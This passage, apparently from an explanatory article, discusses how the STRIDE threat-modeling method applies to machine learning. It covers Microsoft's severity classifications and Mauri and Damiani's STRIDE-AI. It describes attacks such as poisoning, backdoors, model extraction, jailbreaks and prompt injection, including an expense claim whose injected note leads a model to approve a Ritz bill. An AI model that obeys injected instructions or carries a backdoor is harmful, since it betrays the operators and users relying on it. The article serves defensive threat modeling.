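# Extending STRIDE to machine learning models, training data and inference components

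## What does STRIDE ask about a system, and what does machine learning add to that system?

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of security threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Engineers use it in threat modeling, which means examining a system's design to find what an attacker could do to it and what to do about that. Its makers wrote the list in 1999 with operating systems, servers and office software in mind. Since 2019, Microsoft, academic researchers and security practitioners have tried to fit attacks on machine learning into it, and they often disagree about which category a given attack belongs in.

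### Origin and the six threats

In *The threats to our products* (1999), an internal Microsoft memo, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg urged every product team to check its designs against the six threats. They used "threat" for anything that could harm a system's resources, intentionally or not. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes the harm possible, and an attack is what a malicious person does to exploit it. For example, a program that sends unencrypted passwords over a network has a vulnerability, and someone who listens in to collect them is carrying out an attack.

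Before the STRIDE memo, experts who wrote about threats mostly thought hard about a system and published their conclusions. Adam Shostack, who later ran threat modeling for Microsoft's development process, argues in Dark Reading's *20 Years of STRIDE* that the memo was the first attempt to structure the search for threats so that other people could do it. The memo stayed inside Microsoft for more than a decade.

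The table follows a teaching chart by Shostack (2007), *STRIDE chart*. Microsoft's own documents usually call the first property "authentication".

| Threat | Security property it violates | Meaning | Conventional example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Impersonating someone or something | A file that passes itself off as a Windows system file |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Changing a packet as it crosses a local network |
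| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have performed an action | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone not authorized to see it | Publishing a customer list on a web site |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service to users | Crashing a web site |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining capabilities without proper authorization | A remote internet user running commands on a machine |

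### From a diagram to a set of questions

STRIDE starts with a diagram. *Threat Modeling*, an article for software developers by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, uses a data flow diagram with four kinds of element. Processes are running programs. Data stores, such as files and databases, hold data at rest. Data flows carry data from one part to another. External parties are the people and outside systems at the edges of the design.

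The team then adds trust boundaries, dotted lines that show where data passes between parts the team trusts to different degrees. A boundary might run between the public internet and a private network, or between two containers on the same machine. Calls that cross a boundary often need authentication, and data that crosses one may need checking before use, according to Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*.

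Next the team takes each element in turn and asks which of the six threats apply. Not all of them do. A data store can't suffer elevation of privilege, because it only holds data and has no privilege level to raise. An attacker can impersonate a human user, and a human user can deny having done something, but the other four threats make little sense for a party outside the design. These reasons come from a 2007 blog post, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling*, and they lead to the standard table, known as STRIDE per element:

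| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External party | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | | Yes | If it holds logs | Yes | Yes | |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |

The entry for repudiation of data stores has varied over the years. Hernan and colleagues left it blank, and Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a classroom handout drawn from Shostack's 2014 textbook, has a question mark there. Repudiation can apply to data stores because logs are the usual evidence of who did what. An attacker who deletes a log, or floods it with junk entries, can then deny what they did.

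A small design with two processes, two ordinary data stores, four flows and one external party gives 12 + 6 + 12 + 2 = 32 questions. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, says a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements, so there can be several hundred questions. After identifying the threats, the team chooses a mitigation for each, and finally checks that the diagram still matches the code and that every threat has been addressed.

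Hernan and colleagues use the example of an invented company, Fabrikam, which collects sales files from its sales force over the internet and analyses them on a server. Tampering with the incoming flow means changing the sales figures in transit. A more detailed checklist question, about whether the flow has any defence against replayed messages, reveals a threat that the first pass missed. A salesperson could submit the same genuine sales twice and win a trip to Hawaii.

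Shostack traces the per-element table to unpublished work by two colleagues on flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and on reports to Microsoft's security response team. He makes "no claim of universal applicability" for the table and says that it centres on the problems for which Microsoft issues updates. An empty cell therefore reflects, at least in part, what Microsoft had seldom needed to patch by 2008, and presumably very few of its patches up to then involved neural networks.

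### Prompts or categories

In the Fabrikam example, an attacker could delete a name from the list of sales staff, which would stop that person from registering sales. Hernan and colleagues classify this as tampering with the list, but accept that it could also be called denial of service to the salesperson. They advise, "Don't get too hung up over the terminology."

This is good advice if the six threats are used as prompts, because then it only matters that somebody thinks of a threat and writes it down, under whatever name. But people also use the six as categories for threats they have already found, and then the choice of name matters. Another 2007 post, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, argues that classifying a threat is useful because each category has its own set of possible mitigations, so a team that knows the category should know how to deal with the threat. The post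 also concedes that STRIDE is "not a rigorous classification mechanism". For instance, a successful elevation of privilege may well end in tampering.

Microsoft's teams first used STRIDE as a set of prompts, going round the diagram and asking what the spoofing threat to each component was. They found this too ad hoc and decided that the point was to identify threats and put each in "the appropriate bucket". That change led to the per-element table, yet Microsoft's current guidance again has people and tools go through the diagram element by element, asking which threats apply. Shostack prefers to use STRIDE as prompts. The STRIDE chapter of his textbook, O'Reilly's *STRIDE*, describes the method as "more like an elicitation technique". In *PHANTOM-B*, his newer list for language models, Shostack (2026) warns users that they may discover a real threat and still have trouble categorizing it.

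Work on machine learning has used STRIDE in both ways. *SecMLOps* (2026) applied it to a system that detects pedestrians in images. A security engineer ran sessions in which an architect mapped the data flows and a data scientist identified weaknesses specific to the model, and the analysis then covered each element in turn. It included tampering with image data from an external party, a combination that the standard table leaves blank. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), on a protocol that connects language models to outside tools, sorted threats that earlier work had identified into the six categories. This kind of sorting can organize a list of threats, but it doesn't test whether STRIDE would have helped anyone find them.

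Much of the disagreement about applying STRIDE to machine learning is over how to classify threats. Suppose two teams both notice that an outsider could corrupt a training set, but one calls it tampering and the other calls it spoofing. The difference doesn't matter if they use STRIDE's categories only as prompts for finding threats, because both found the problem. But if they use the categories to classify threats, they may end up with different defences or severity ratings for the same flaw.

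### The parts that machine learning adds

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program uses examples to adjust the weights so that the model gives better answers. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. A classifier outputs a label, such as "stop sign", and a language model outputs text. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools.

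None of this calls for new symbols. Shostack notes in *PHANTOM-B* that ordinary data flow diagrams can accommodate language models and the servers that give them tools. Microsoft's guidance already names models and training data as examples of assets, meaning things worth protecting. A straightforward way to place the new parts is this:

| Part | What it is | Place on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Web sites, sensors, users or vendors that supply examples | External parties |
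| Training set | The collected examples, with labels if the task needs them | Data store |
| Training code | The program that turns the training set into weights | Process |
| Weights | The values that training produced, usually in a file | Data store |
| Inference service | The program that loads the weights and answers queries | Process |
| Prompts | The operator's standing instructions and the user's requests to a language model | Data flows, plus a data store for saved instructions |
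| Retrieved documents | Text that the system looks up and adds to the prompt | Data store and data flow |
| Tools | Programs that an agent can call, such as a browser or a command line | Processes or external parties |

How much of this a team has to draw depends on how it runs the model. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes organizations that train their own model, run one they have downloaded, or call someone else's over the internet. For a caller, the training set and the weights lie across a trust boundary. The caller can't repair them, but has to consider what each call reveals to the provider. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* also illustrates the difference between threats to the system, such as theft of a model, and threats from it, such as a phishing email that someone writes with the model. STRIDE, applied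 to a design, mainly covers threats to the system.

The symbols fit, but some of the parts behave unusually for their type. A file of weights is data at rest, yet it determines the inference service's behavior, as code does in conventional software. A change to the training set affects the service only after training has turned it into weights, perhaps months later, and nobody can spot the change by reading the weights file. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can work as a command.

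### The attacks

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker must control. The last column of the table below draws on this classification.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Access that can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts training data or the training process so that the finished model misbehaves. With a backdoor, it misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. | Adding or changing some training examples, or control of the model or training code |
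| Evasion (adversarial perturbation) | Alters an input so that an unmodified model gives the wrong output, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. | Sending inputs, or placing objects in front of a camera |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs private training data or features from a model's outputs. | Queries |
| Membership inference | Works out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. | Queries |
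| Model extraction (model stealing) | Copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. | Queries |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that make the model consume far more time or energy than usual. | Queries |
| Prompt injection | Gets a language model to follow text or other input as an instruction, against the wishes of its operator or user. It is indirect when the input arrives in content that the model reads. | Queries, or writing something that the model will later read |
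| Jailbreak | Gets a model to produce what its safety training or policy forbids. | Queries |

People use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" loosely. Shostack, for example, counts it as prompt injection when a user gets napalm instructions from a chatbot by telling it a story about a grandmother, but by the definitions here it is a jailbreak. His other grandmother example is a clearer case of injection. An employee adds a note to an expense claim saying that Grandma always found it better to approve out-of-policy expenses than to argue, and the language model that processes claims pays the employee's bill at the Ritz.

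### Attacks that need no break-in

Most of these attacks are difficult for STRIDE because, as the access column shows, the attacker only needs to send inputs to an inference service and receive its outputs, which is what the service is for. NIST considers black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows almost nothing about the model's internals, the most practical kind because they use interfaces "readily available for normal use". In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) listed eleven deliberate attacks and judged that seven of them violate no traditional notion of access or authorization. The other four, such as swapping a model for a corrupted copy while a customer downloads it, are much easier for STRIDE to handle.

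Model extraction also happens outside laboratories. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini, Google's language model, apparently meant to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign as it ran. Such extraction breaks Google's terms of service, but the people doing it have legitimate access to the model.

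STRIDE's definitions depend heavily on permission. Information disclosure means exposure to someone "not authorized to see it". Hernan and colleagues define integrity as data and resources changing only in appropriate ways and by appropriate people. A customer who buys 100,000 answers to train a rival model has permission to see each one, but the definition of information disclosure gives no obvious way to decide whether the customer also has permission to have what the answers reveal together.

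Conventional attackers can also use ordinary inputs. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. But that attacker gains a power the operator never granted, and a program that properly separates data from commands prevents the attack. With a doctored photograph of a stop sign, a permitted user sends a permitted kind of input and gets back a permitted kind of output that is wrong, so even a well-written access check would not block the request.

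Kohnfelder and Garg described a related problem in 1999. Under the heading "Beyond the basic threats", they separately discussed administrators who turn rogue and trusted programs that send a user's details back to the vendor, and said that software alone could not fully deal with such cases. Those people and programs hold a lot of power, so reducing it helps. Someone attacking a model through its inference service may hold only the smallest permission available, which is to send a query and read the answer. The operator can limit how much each person uses that permission, but can't withdraw it from everyone without closing the service.

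## How has Microsoft fitted attacks on machine learning into its threat modeling and triage?

In November 2019 Microsoft published three linked documents on attacks against machine learning: a taxonomy of failures, a guide to threat modeling, and a supplement to its bug bar, the table that sets which reported flaws count as vulnerabilities and how severe each kind is. None of the three simply sorts the attacks into STRIDE's six categories. The guide comes closest, comparing each attack with older, more familiar problems, some of which are STRIDE categories.

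### The taxonomy of failures

Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* because engineers, lawyers and policymakers couldn't keep up with the research, which had produced more than 200 papers on adversarial attacks in two years. Besides the 11 deliberate attacks, they list six unintentional failures, such as a system that exploits a badly specified goal. They tested an early version with Microsoft teams and 23 outside partners and found that developers and lawyers kept describing machine learning failures as familiar attacks such as data theft, so they set out to explain how the failures differ from conventional ones. Yet the threat modeling guide that Siva Kumar and three others published alongside the taxonomy often describes machine learning failures as familiar attacks too.

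The taxonomy records whether each attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. This part of the taxonomy omits the other three properties behind STRIDE (authenticity, non-repudiation and authorization). The three it includes can also fit the attacks poorly. Siva Kumar and colleagues define integrity as an assurance that only authorized parties can modify the machine learning system. They then mark perturbation (their name for evasion) as an integrity failure, although the attacker modifies only a query, not the system.

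They also record how much the attacker has to know, and whether the attack violates the "traditional technological notion of access/authorization". The seven attacks marked "No" can require very little access or effort. An attacker needed only a Twitter account to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Researchers copied a credit-risk model from BigML, a prediction service, with 1,150 queries in under 10 minutes.

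The four attacks marked "Yes" are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. In one, a malicious provider recovers a customer's training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues concede that this may not be an access problem, depending on the contract between the provider and the customer. The same technical act could therefore be marked "Yes" for one customer and "No" for another.

### The guide and its parallels

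*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) supplements the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), Microsoft's standard process for building secure software. The guide is for design reviews in which security engineers and data scientists have to understand each other without learning each other's jobs.

The guide's first half consists mostly of review questions. Teams are to assume that their training data and its provider are already compromised. Marshall and colleagues considered poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because teams had no standard way to detect bad entries and relied on unvetted public datasets. They ask how a team would know that its data was poisoned, whether it could go back to an earlier model, and how it would notice outputs that are wrong but raise no errors. Other questions concern harm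 to customers and dependence on outside suppliers. They also warn about partners who have valid credentials but use a model inappropriately, for example by building a deepfake generator on top of a face recognition service, though they admit that there is "a gray area here".

The second half describes each of the 11 attacks and gives possible mitigations, a severity and a "traditional parallel". Microsoft's severity ratings, from highest to lowest, are Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. The table splits perturbation and poisoning into variants, as the guide does.

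| Attack | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation: targeted misclassification | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Perturbation: source/target misclassification | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Perturbation: random misclassification | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| Perturbation: confidence reduction | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
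| Poisoning: targeted | Trojaned host, through which an attacker persists on the network | Critical |
| Poisoning: indiscriminate | Authenticated denial of service against a high-value asset | Important |
| Model inversion | Targeted, covert information disclosure | Important; Critical if the data is sensitive or personal |
| Membership inference | Data privacy | None: "a privacy issue, not a security issue" |
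| Model stealing | "Unauthenticated, read-only tampering of system data, targeted high-value information disclosure?" | Important for security-sensitive models; otherwise Moderate |
| Neural net reprogramming (making a model do a task its creator never intended) | None: an abuse scenario | Important to Critical |
| Adversarial example in the physical world | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
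| Malicious provider recovering training data | Targeted information disclosure | Important if the data is personal; otherwise Moderate |
| Attack on the supply chain | Compromised third-party non-security dependency; app store unknowingly hosting malware | Critical |
| Backdoor from a malicious trainer | Compromised third-party security dependency, software update mechanism or certificate authority | Critical |
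| Exploiting ordinary software dependencies | Compromised open source dependency; web server vulnerability | Variable, up to Critical |

Nine of the 15 rows include a STRIDE category. Elevation of privilege, denial of service and information disclosure each appear in at least three rows, while spoofing and repudiation appear in none. The closest match to spoofing is the comparison of a backdoored model to a compromised certificate authority, an organization that vouches for the identity of websites. Someone who controls a certificate authority can impersonate other people's sites, but Marshall and colleagues don't connect the comparison to spoofing.

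Tampering appears only once, surprisingly as the parallel for model stealing. The phrase "read-only tampering" is close to a contradiction. "Unauthenticated" is also odd, because the same entry describes attackers who recreate the model "by legitimately querying" it. The parallel ends in the list's only question mark, so Marshall and colleagues evidently had doubts too. They compare poisoning, in which an attacker may really alter stored data, to a trojaned host in one variant and denial of service in the other.

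Marshall and colleagues write that the result of a perturbation attack "isn't necessarily an access violation or EOP" (elevation of privilege), because the attack reduces the model's accuracy. A few lines later they give remote elevation of privilege as the parallel for the two targeted variants, on the grounds that the attacker is "now in control of your model". The wording "isn't necessarily" allows for this, but an attacker who makes a model mislabel one image controls that answer without gaining any new permission. The taxonomy likewise classifies perturbation as no violation of access.

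The choice of parallels makes more sense as a way of setting severity. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* groups conventional flaws by severity and then by type. It rates elevation of privilege by a remote anonymous user Critical, targeted disclosure of personal information Important, and a logged-in user's persistent denial of service "against a high value asset" Important. The guide uses very similar phrases and mostly gives the same ratings. For model inversion, Marshall and colleagues write that the severity "defaults to important per the standard SDL bug bar". So they probably chose some of the parallels at least partly because the attack seemed about as bad as the older one. The ratings don't always match, though. The sample bug bar rates a temporary denial of service no higher than Moderate unless a small effort by the attacker has a disproportionately large effect, while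 the guide rates random misclassification Important.

This may also explain why repudiation is one of the two missing categories. The sample bug bar includes every STRIDE category except repudiation, so comparing an attack with repudiation would not have provided a severity rating. It doesn't explain why spoofing is missing, because the bug bar has several spoofing entries.

Comparing an attack on machine learning to a traditional threat can help a team rate its severity but mislead the team about how to defend against it. Microsoft originally argued for classifying threats because each category has its own mitigations, and those for elevation of privilege are mainly checks on what a user may do. Perturbation is compared to elevation of privilege, but almost all the mitigations that Marshall and colleagues recommend for it are of other kinds, such as training the model on adversarial examples,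 filtering noise out of its internal features, or comparing its answers on the original input and a simplified one. The comparison between model inversion and an ordinary information leak is much more useful for choosing a defence, because a team might try strong access control, limits on the number of queries and minimal output against either.

The bug bar supplement, also by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), is for people who handle reported flaws. It covers only deliberate attacks and has nine rows instead of 11. It merges the two kinds of malicious provider and omits ordinary software dependencies, presumably because the standard bug bar already covers them. It includes membership inference, although the guide leaves that to Microsoft's privacy staff. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that the supplement rates each vulnerability, but the version Microsoft now publishes has no severity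 column and refers readers to a newer classification.

### Shostack's objections

Shostack reviewed the taxonomy and the guide in *Threat Modeling Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, in January 2020. He welcomed them and said the problem was really hard, but he had several objections.

Shostack called the taxonomy's column on access "a poster child for why diagrams are so helpful". Siva Kumar and colleagues give the example of noise added to an X-ray image, which changes a model's reading from normal to abnormal, and say that the attacker needs no special privileges. In the system Shostack imagined and diagrammed, an attacker who has altered the image still needs write permission to put it back into the store of clinical images. Altering the file is also tampering, which he regards as a traditional misuse.

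Shostack is right about the system he drew, but whether the attack violates access depends on where the model sits and who supplies the images, so no single "Yes" or "No" can be correct for every system. For example, if a clinic uploads its own scans to an outside service for a reading, someone at the clinic can add noise before uploading without any permission beyond what the clinic already has. A diagram of a particular system would show which answer applies. Shostack also suggested that the taxonomy could define "misuse" and "traditional notions" more precisely, which would have helped too.

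In the same passage he concedes that he wouldn't generally expect a team using STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks unless its members had special training. If he's right, STRIDE probably won't lead anyone to think of the X-ray attack, though a team can use it to name the attack once somebody has thought of it.

The guide's heading about changing how you view trust boundaries puzzled Shostack. He read it as advice to consider where training data comes from and remember the trust boundaries there, and he couldn't see why this was a change. His objection seems fair about where the boundary goes, since data from an outside supplier has always crossed one. Marshall and colleagues give the example of a company that collects oil futures data from a well-known, trusted site, which an attacker then breaks into. Any competent diagram would show a boundary between the company and that site.

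A team may be able to do less at the boundary when the data feeds a model. The usual advice is to validate incoming data, and a program can check that a price is a number in a plausible range. It's much harder to check whether a plausible price is there to mislead the model, and the guide notes the lack of standard detections. The guide would have been clearer if it had said that the boundary is an old one but the usual check is much weaker there.

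Shostack also argued that so many of the questions are review questions that threat modeling sounds like something a security advisor does just before launch. He rewrote some of them in the future tense, so that "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" became "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?" The text only partly supports him. Marshall and colleagues describe the guide as a reference for "security design reviews", which can happen early, and they never recommend waiting until the end. But some questions, like the one about a sudden drop in the model's confidence, only make sense for a system that is already running, and a team could easily get the impression Shostack feared.

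Shostack was also surprised to find very little about bias, such as face recognition that works less well for some racial groups. He pointed out that three of the eight questions about harm to customers concern trolling or bad publicity. His criticism is fair. One of the eight questions mentions "overtly biased data", but it adds "such as from trolls", so the guide treats bias as something that hostile people put into a model. Shostack was concerned that a model can also learn bias from uncorrupted data that represents the world accurately. He acknowledged that Microsoft might deal with this elsewhere in its development process.

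He left open whether to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE, an approach he was trying in his own courses, or to build a new model of attacks. PHANTOM-B, his list for language models, came six years later.

### New categories for reported flaws

Microsoft built new categories for triage, which means deciding which reported flaws to fix and how urgently. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives the reports, introduced the categories in 2023 in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*.

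Inference manipulation covered attacks that change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself, including input perturbation and what Microsoft then called "command injection". Microsoft avoided the phrase "prompt injection" because getting text into a prompt isn't a vulnerability in itself. The injected commands, which could be carried by an image as well as text, had to change the model's behavior substantially, for example by making it do a completely different task. For perturbation, a researcher had to show a clear alteration of valid inputs that consistently produced errors and demonstrably affected security.

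Model manipulation covers attacks during training, whether on the data, the code or the settings. The researcher also had to show an effect on the finished model. A backdoor counted only if it survived to the end of training and somebody could trigger it afterwards.

Inferential information disclosure occurs when an attacker works something out from a model's answers. The attacker might infer whether a record was in the training data, the record's sensitive details, the model's weights, or the contents of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or another user's input. Microsoft separated this from ordinary information disclosure, in which the attacker gets the data directly. Because an inference can be wrong, Microsoft counts these flaws only if the attacker can reach sufficient confidence.

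Microsoft kept the old categories for everything else. If someone steals a model's weights through a badly configured storage account, Microsoft calls it information disclosure. Altering the stored weights is tampering, and making the model respond slowly is denial of service.

This line is fairly clear for the first two. Copying a weights file doesn't involve querying the model, while reconstructing the weights from its answers does, and Microsoft files the two attacks under different headings even though both give the attacker a copy. But the same line doesn't explain how Microsoft classifies slow responses. An attacker can slow a model down using only carefully chosen queries, and Microsoft saw no need for a new category there. This may be because a slow service is easy to recognize as a loss of availability whatever caused it, while a wrong answer or an inferred fact doesn't fit an existing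 category as obviously.

The new scheme settled some of the doubts of 2019. Microsoft added three categories to its bug bar, which meant it had largely given up trying to fit these attacks into the old ones. Model stealing no longer needed a tentative comparison to a conventional threat, and perturbation was no longer compared to elevation of privilege. Membership inference, which the guide had left to privacy staff, became a vulnerability type like the others.

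### Severity by consequence

Microsoft has since revised the classification, renaming "command injection" to "prompt injection" and tying severity more explicitly to what the attacker achieves. In the revised table, a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker extract another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to click at least once. If the attacker can only influence what the model says, the flaw is a "content-related issue", which has no severity and which Microsoft assesses separately under its responsible AI principles. The same three levels apply to perturbation.

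| Attack | 2019 guide | Revised classification |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Critical if targeted, otherwise Important | Critical or Important if it exposes another user's data or acts on their behalf; otherwise a content issue |
| Poisoning | Critical if targeted, otherwise Important | Critical if the model affects other users; Low if it affects only the attacker |
| Reconstructing training data | Important, or Critical if sensitive or personal | Important, Moderate or Low |
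| Membership inference | None | Moderate or Low |
| Model stealing | Important or Moderate | Critical, Important or Low |
| Extracting a system prompt | Not listed | Not in scope |

This revision keeps the model manipulation category with one change. It rates poisoning that affects only the attacker as Low, whereas Microsoft considered it out of scope in 2023. Microsoft reserves the right to change any of these ratings, and its bounty rules already refer to the document by a longer title, so further versions are likely and may rate such poisoning differently.

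For the inferential attacks, severity depends on how confidential the exposed information is. The confidentiality levels come from Microsoft's bug bar for online services, which puts customer and payment data in the top class, Highly Confidential, and confidential source code one class lower. Under these rules, reconstructing customer records from a model is rated Important, while copying a confidential model is rated Critical. The order was reversed in 2019, when leaking personal data could be Critical and stealing a model was never more than Important.

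In 2023 the severity of extracting a system prompt depended on how confidential the prompt was. The revision puts extraction out of scope regardless of the prompt's classification. Likewise, under its AI bug bounty rules, Microsoft typically pays nothing for attempts to leak a system prompt or for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. The rules also exclude cases in which a model only simulates running code that someone gave it. Actually running that code on a server would be a clear case of elevation of privilege, so a researcher could easily mistake a convincing simulation for a serious flaw.

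The revised severities return to something like STRIDE. Extracting another user's data is information disclosure, and performing privileged actions in their name looks a lot like elevation of privilege, perhaps with some spoofing. Microsoft names the flaw after the attacker's technique but rates it by a consequence that STRIDE already covered. The AI classification also lowers the severity of attacks that need user interaction, as Microsoft's bug bar for Windows does, but it does so more readily. The Windows bug bar lowers the severity of a remote attack only if the victim has to do something "extensive", such as typing in an address, and following a link in an email doesn't count. In the AI classification, a single click is enough to lower a Critical flaw to Important.

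This approach suits an assistant that can read a user's mail better than it suits other kinds of model. In 2019 Marshall and colleagues gave a Critical rating to an attack in which coloured light shining on a stop sign made a self-driving car run the sign. The attack doesn't leak another user's data, and the attacker doesn't perform an action on anybody's account. Read literally, the revised table would treat it as manipulated output and so as a content issue, which surely nobody would want for an attack that could cause a car crash. Microsoft does say it can classify flaws outside the table at its own discretion. It seems to have written the table mostly with chatbots and assistants in mind, despite the table's broader title.

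### The guidance of 2026

In February 2026 Microsoft announced an extension of the SDL for AI, writing that traditional threat models "fail to account for" attacks such as prompt injection, data poisoning and malicious interactions with tools. It also argued that AI systems collapse trust boundaries because they blend data, tools and agents into one platform. In one of its examples, an attacker poisons a login system's model so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, and anyone who presents the picture can then get in. This is spoofing, the category missing from the 2019 parallels, and it can apply to poisoning when the model's job is to check identities.

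Microsoft later gave fuller advice in *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*. It recommends that teams start with assets rather than attacks. The assets include users' safety and their trust in the system, private data, the integrity of instructions and prompts, and the integrity of an agent's actions. Teams should decide early what the system must never do, then study how it actually operates, including how it assembles each prompt from instructions, memory and outside documents. Microsoft regards this assembly as a security boundary in its own right.

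Teams then consider misuse by asking who might attack the system, what that person wants and how the system could help them. They also have to consider accidents, such as people using an answer outside the context it was designed for or accepting a wrong one because the mistake is hard to spot. A conventional STRIDE analysis of an attacker's options wouldn't normally include users who trust a chatbot too readily.

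Microsoft also rejects the common practice of ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. In a service with 3 billion interactions a day, a failure that occurs once in a million interactions would happen about 3,000 times a day. Microsoft therefore argues that impact should decide which risks come first, and likelihood should only influence the response. People can handle rare failures, while frequent ones need automatic controls. This argument doesn't quite rule out the older method, because a team could multiply impact by the expected number of failures per day instead of the chance per interaction, and the result would show how serious the risk is.

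The guidance doesn't mention STRIDE, isn't organized around its six categories under other names, and doesn't involve checking each element of a diagram for all six threats. It does touch on some of the same threats. It lists privilege escalation and the covert removal of data among familiar risks that take unfamiliar forms, and it mentions tampering in a comparison of attack surfaces. Its advice to log prompts and trace every action to its source partly addresses repudiation.

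Microsoft's AI guidance exaggerates some of the differences from the company's older practice. It says that traditional threat modeling assumes teams can eliminate risks, but Microsoft's general page on threat modeling, which still teaches STRIDE, says that security is "not 'all or nothing'" and recommends partial mitigations. That page also has teams identify assets, including customer trust, before threats. It warns that STRIDE may miss important design flaws and that teams also have to think like an attacker, though it recommends the list to beginners who might otherwise overlook whole kinds of threat. The bigger changes in the AI guidance are its attention to accidents and its expectation that the model will sometimes misinterpret input, so the rest of the system has to limit the damage.

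The 2019 guide is still in use. The general page links to it, and so does Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter version of the 2026 advice that doesn't use STRIDE either. The shorter version recommends the 2019 guide to teams whose generative AI applications handle sensitive data, and advises them to treat all outside input as untrusted and keep it separate from the system's instructions. The 2019 guide has useful questions about training data but no entry for prompt injection. Its closest entry is neural net reprogramming, for which it advises controlling access to the model and taking down the offender's account. Those measures wouldn't stop an instruction hidden in a document that a legitimate user asks the model to read.

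## How is STRIDE applied asset by asset across the machine learning lifecycle?

Microsoft's 2026 guidance tells teams to start with assets rather than attacks. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) had already applied STRIDE this way, identifying which of the six threats apply to each kind of data that a machine learning project uses. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) extended the method to models and their designs. A later framework, also called *STRIDE-AI* (2026), instead looks for threats at trust boundaries.

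Mauri and Damiani wrote for security practitioners who have to assess a machine learning system without being machine learning experts. They complained that Microsoft's 2019 documents didn't define the security properties behind STRIDE, which is mostly fair, since Microsoft's taxonomy covered only three of the six properties. Their method lists the ways an asset can fail, links each failure to the security property it violates, and links that property to a STRIDE threat.

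### The assets

Their lifecycle starts with requirements and continues through data management, model learning, tuning, deployment and maintenance. They put the assets from these stages into six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. Artefacts are mostly designs, such as the model's architecture or the layout of the hardware that runs it.

Mauri and Damiani divide data much more finely than a data flow diagram, where a training set is usually a single data store. They distinguish raw, pre-processed and labelled data, augmented data (extra examples made by transforming existing ones) and validation data (examples for checking the model during training). They also list the project's requirements, the test cases for a model in use, and the model's outputs as data.

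The 2022 paper identifies failures and threats for 18 assets (eight kinds of data, six model assets and four artefacts), but not for actors, processes or tools. This is a gap because spoofing and repudiation often involve people. A team worried about a dishonest data labeller would have to use the standard per-element table.

### From a failure to a threat

To find out how each asset can fail, Mauri and Damiani borrow failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers first used in the military and then in aerospace and other industries. A failure mode is a way in which something can fail, and an effect is the harm that follows. The analysis has four steps:

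1. The people responsible for an asset list its functions.
2. Managers note what each function needs from other assets.
3. They identify defects that could impair a function, with causes or effects for each.
4. Security analysts map these failure modes to threats.

Mauri and Damiani provide questions for the first three steps, such as "What must the asset not do?" and "How could the asset be abused or misused?"

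Validation data, for example, is used to test the model on unfamiliar examples during training. Teams often stop training when the error on these examples rises, because this suggests that the model is fitting its training data too closely. If an attacker alters the validation data, the error may jump misleadingly and end the training early. Mauri and Damiani warn that a single change may be enough. In STRIDE, this attack is tampering, because it violates the data's integrity, and denial of service, because it violates availability by making the finished model less useful.

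Asking how an asset could fail before asking who might attack it can reveal problems that a search for intruders would miss. Raw data fails if it doesn't represent the population that the model will deal with. This often happens by accident, but Mauri and Damiani also cite reports of companies that published biased data in the hope that competitors would train on it. Such a company doesn't break into any system or alter anyone else's files, but a team that has asked how its raw data could be unrepresentative might still think of this threat.

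The analysis takes a lot of work. Mauri and Damiani concede that no team can list every failure on the first attempt, and they expect teams to keep updating the list as the system changes and researchers discover new weaknesses.

### The redefined properties

The mapping from failures to threats depends on what each security property means for machine learning. These are their definitions in slightly simpler words:

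| Property | Meaning for machine learning | Threat that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Others can verify that the model produced the output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorized third parties can't change or add to information that the model uses or generates during its lifecycle | Tampering |
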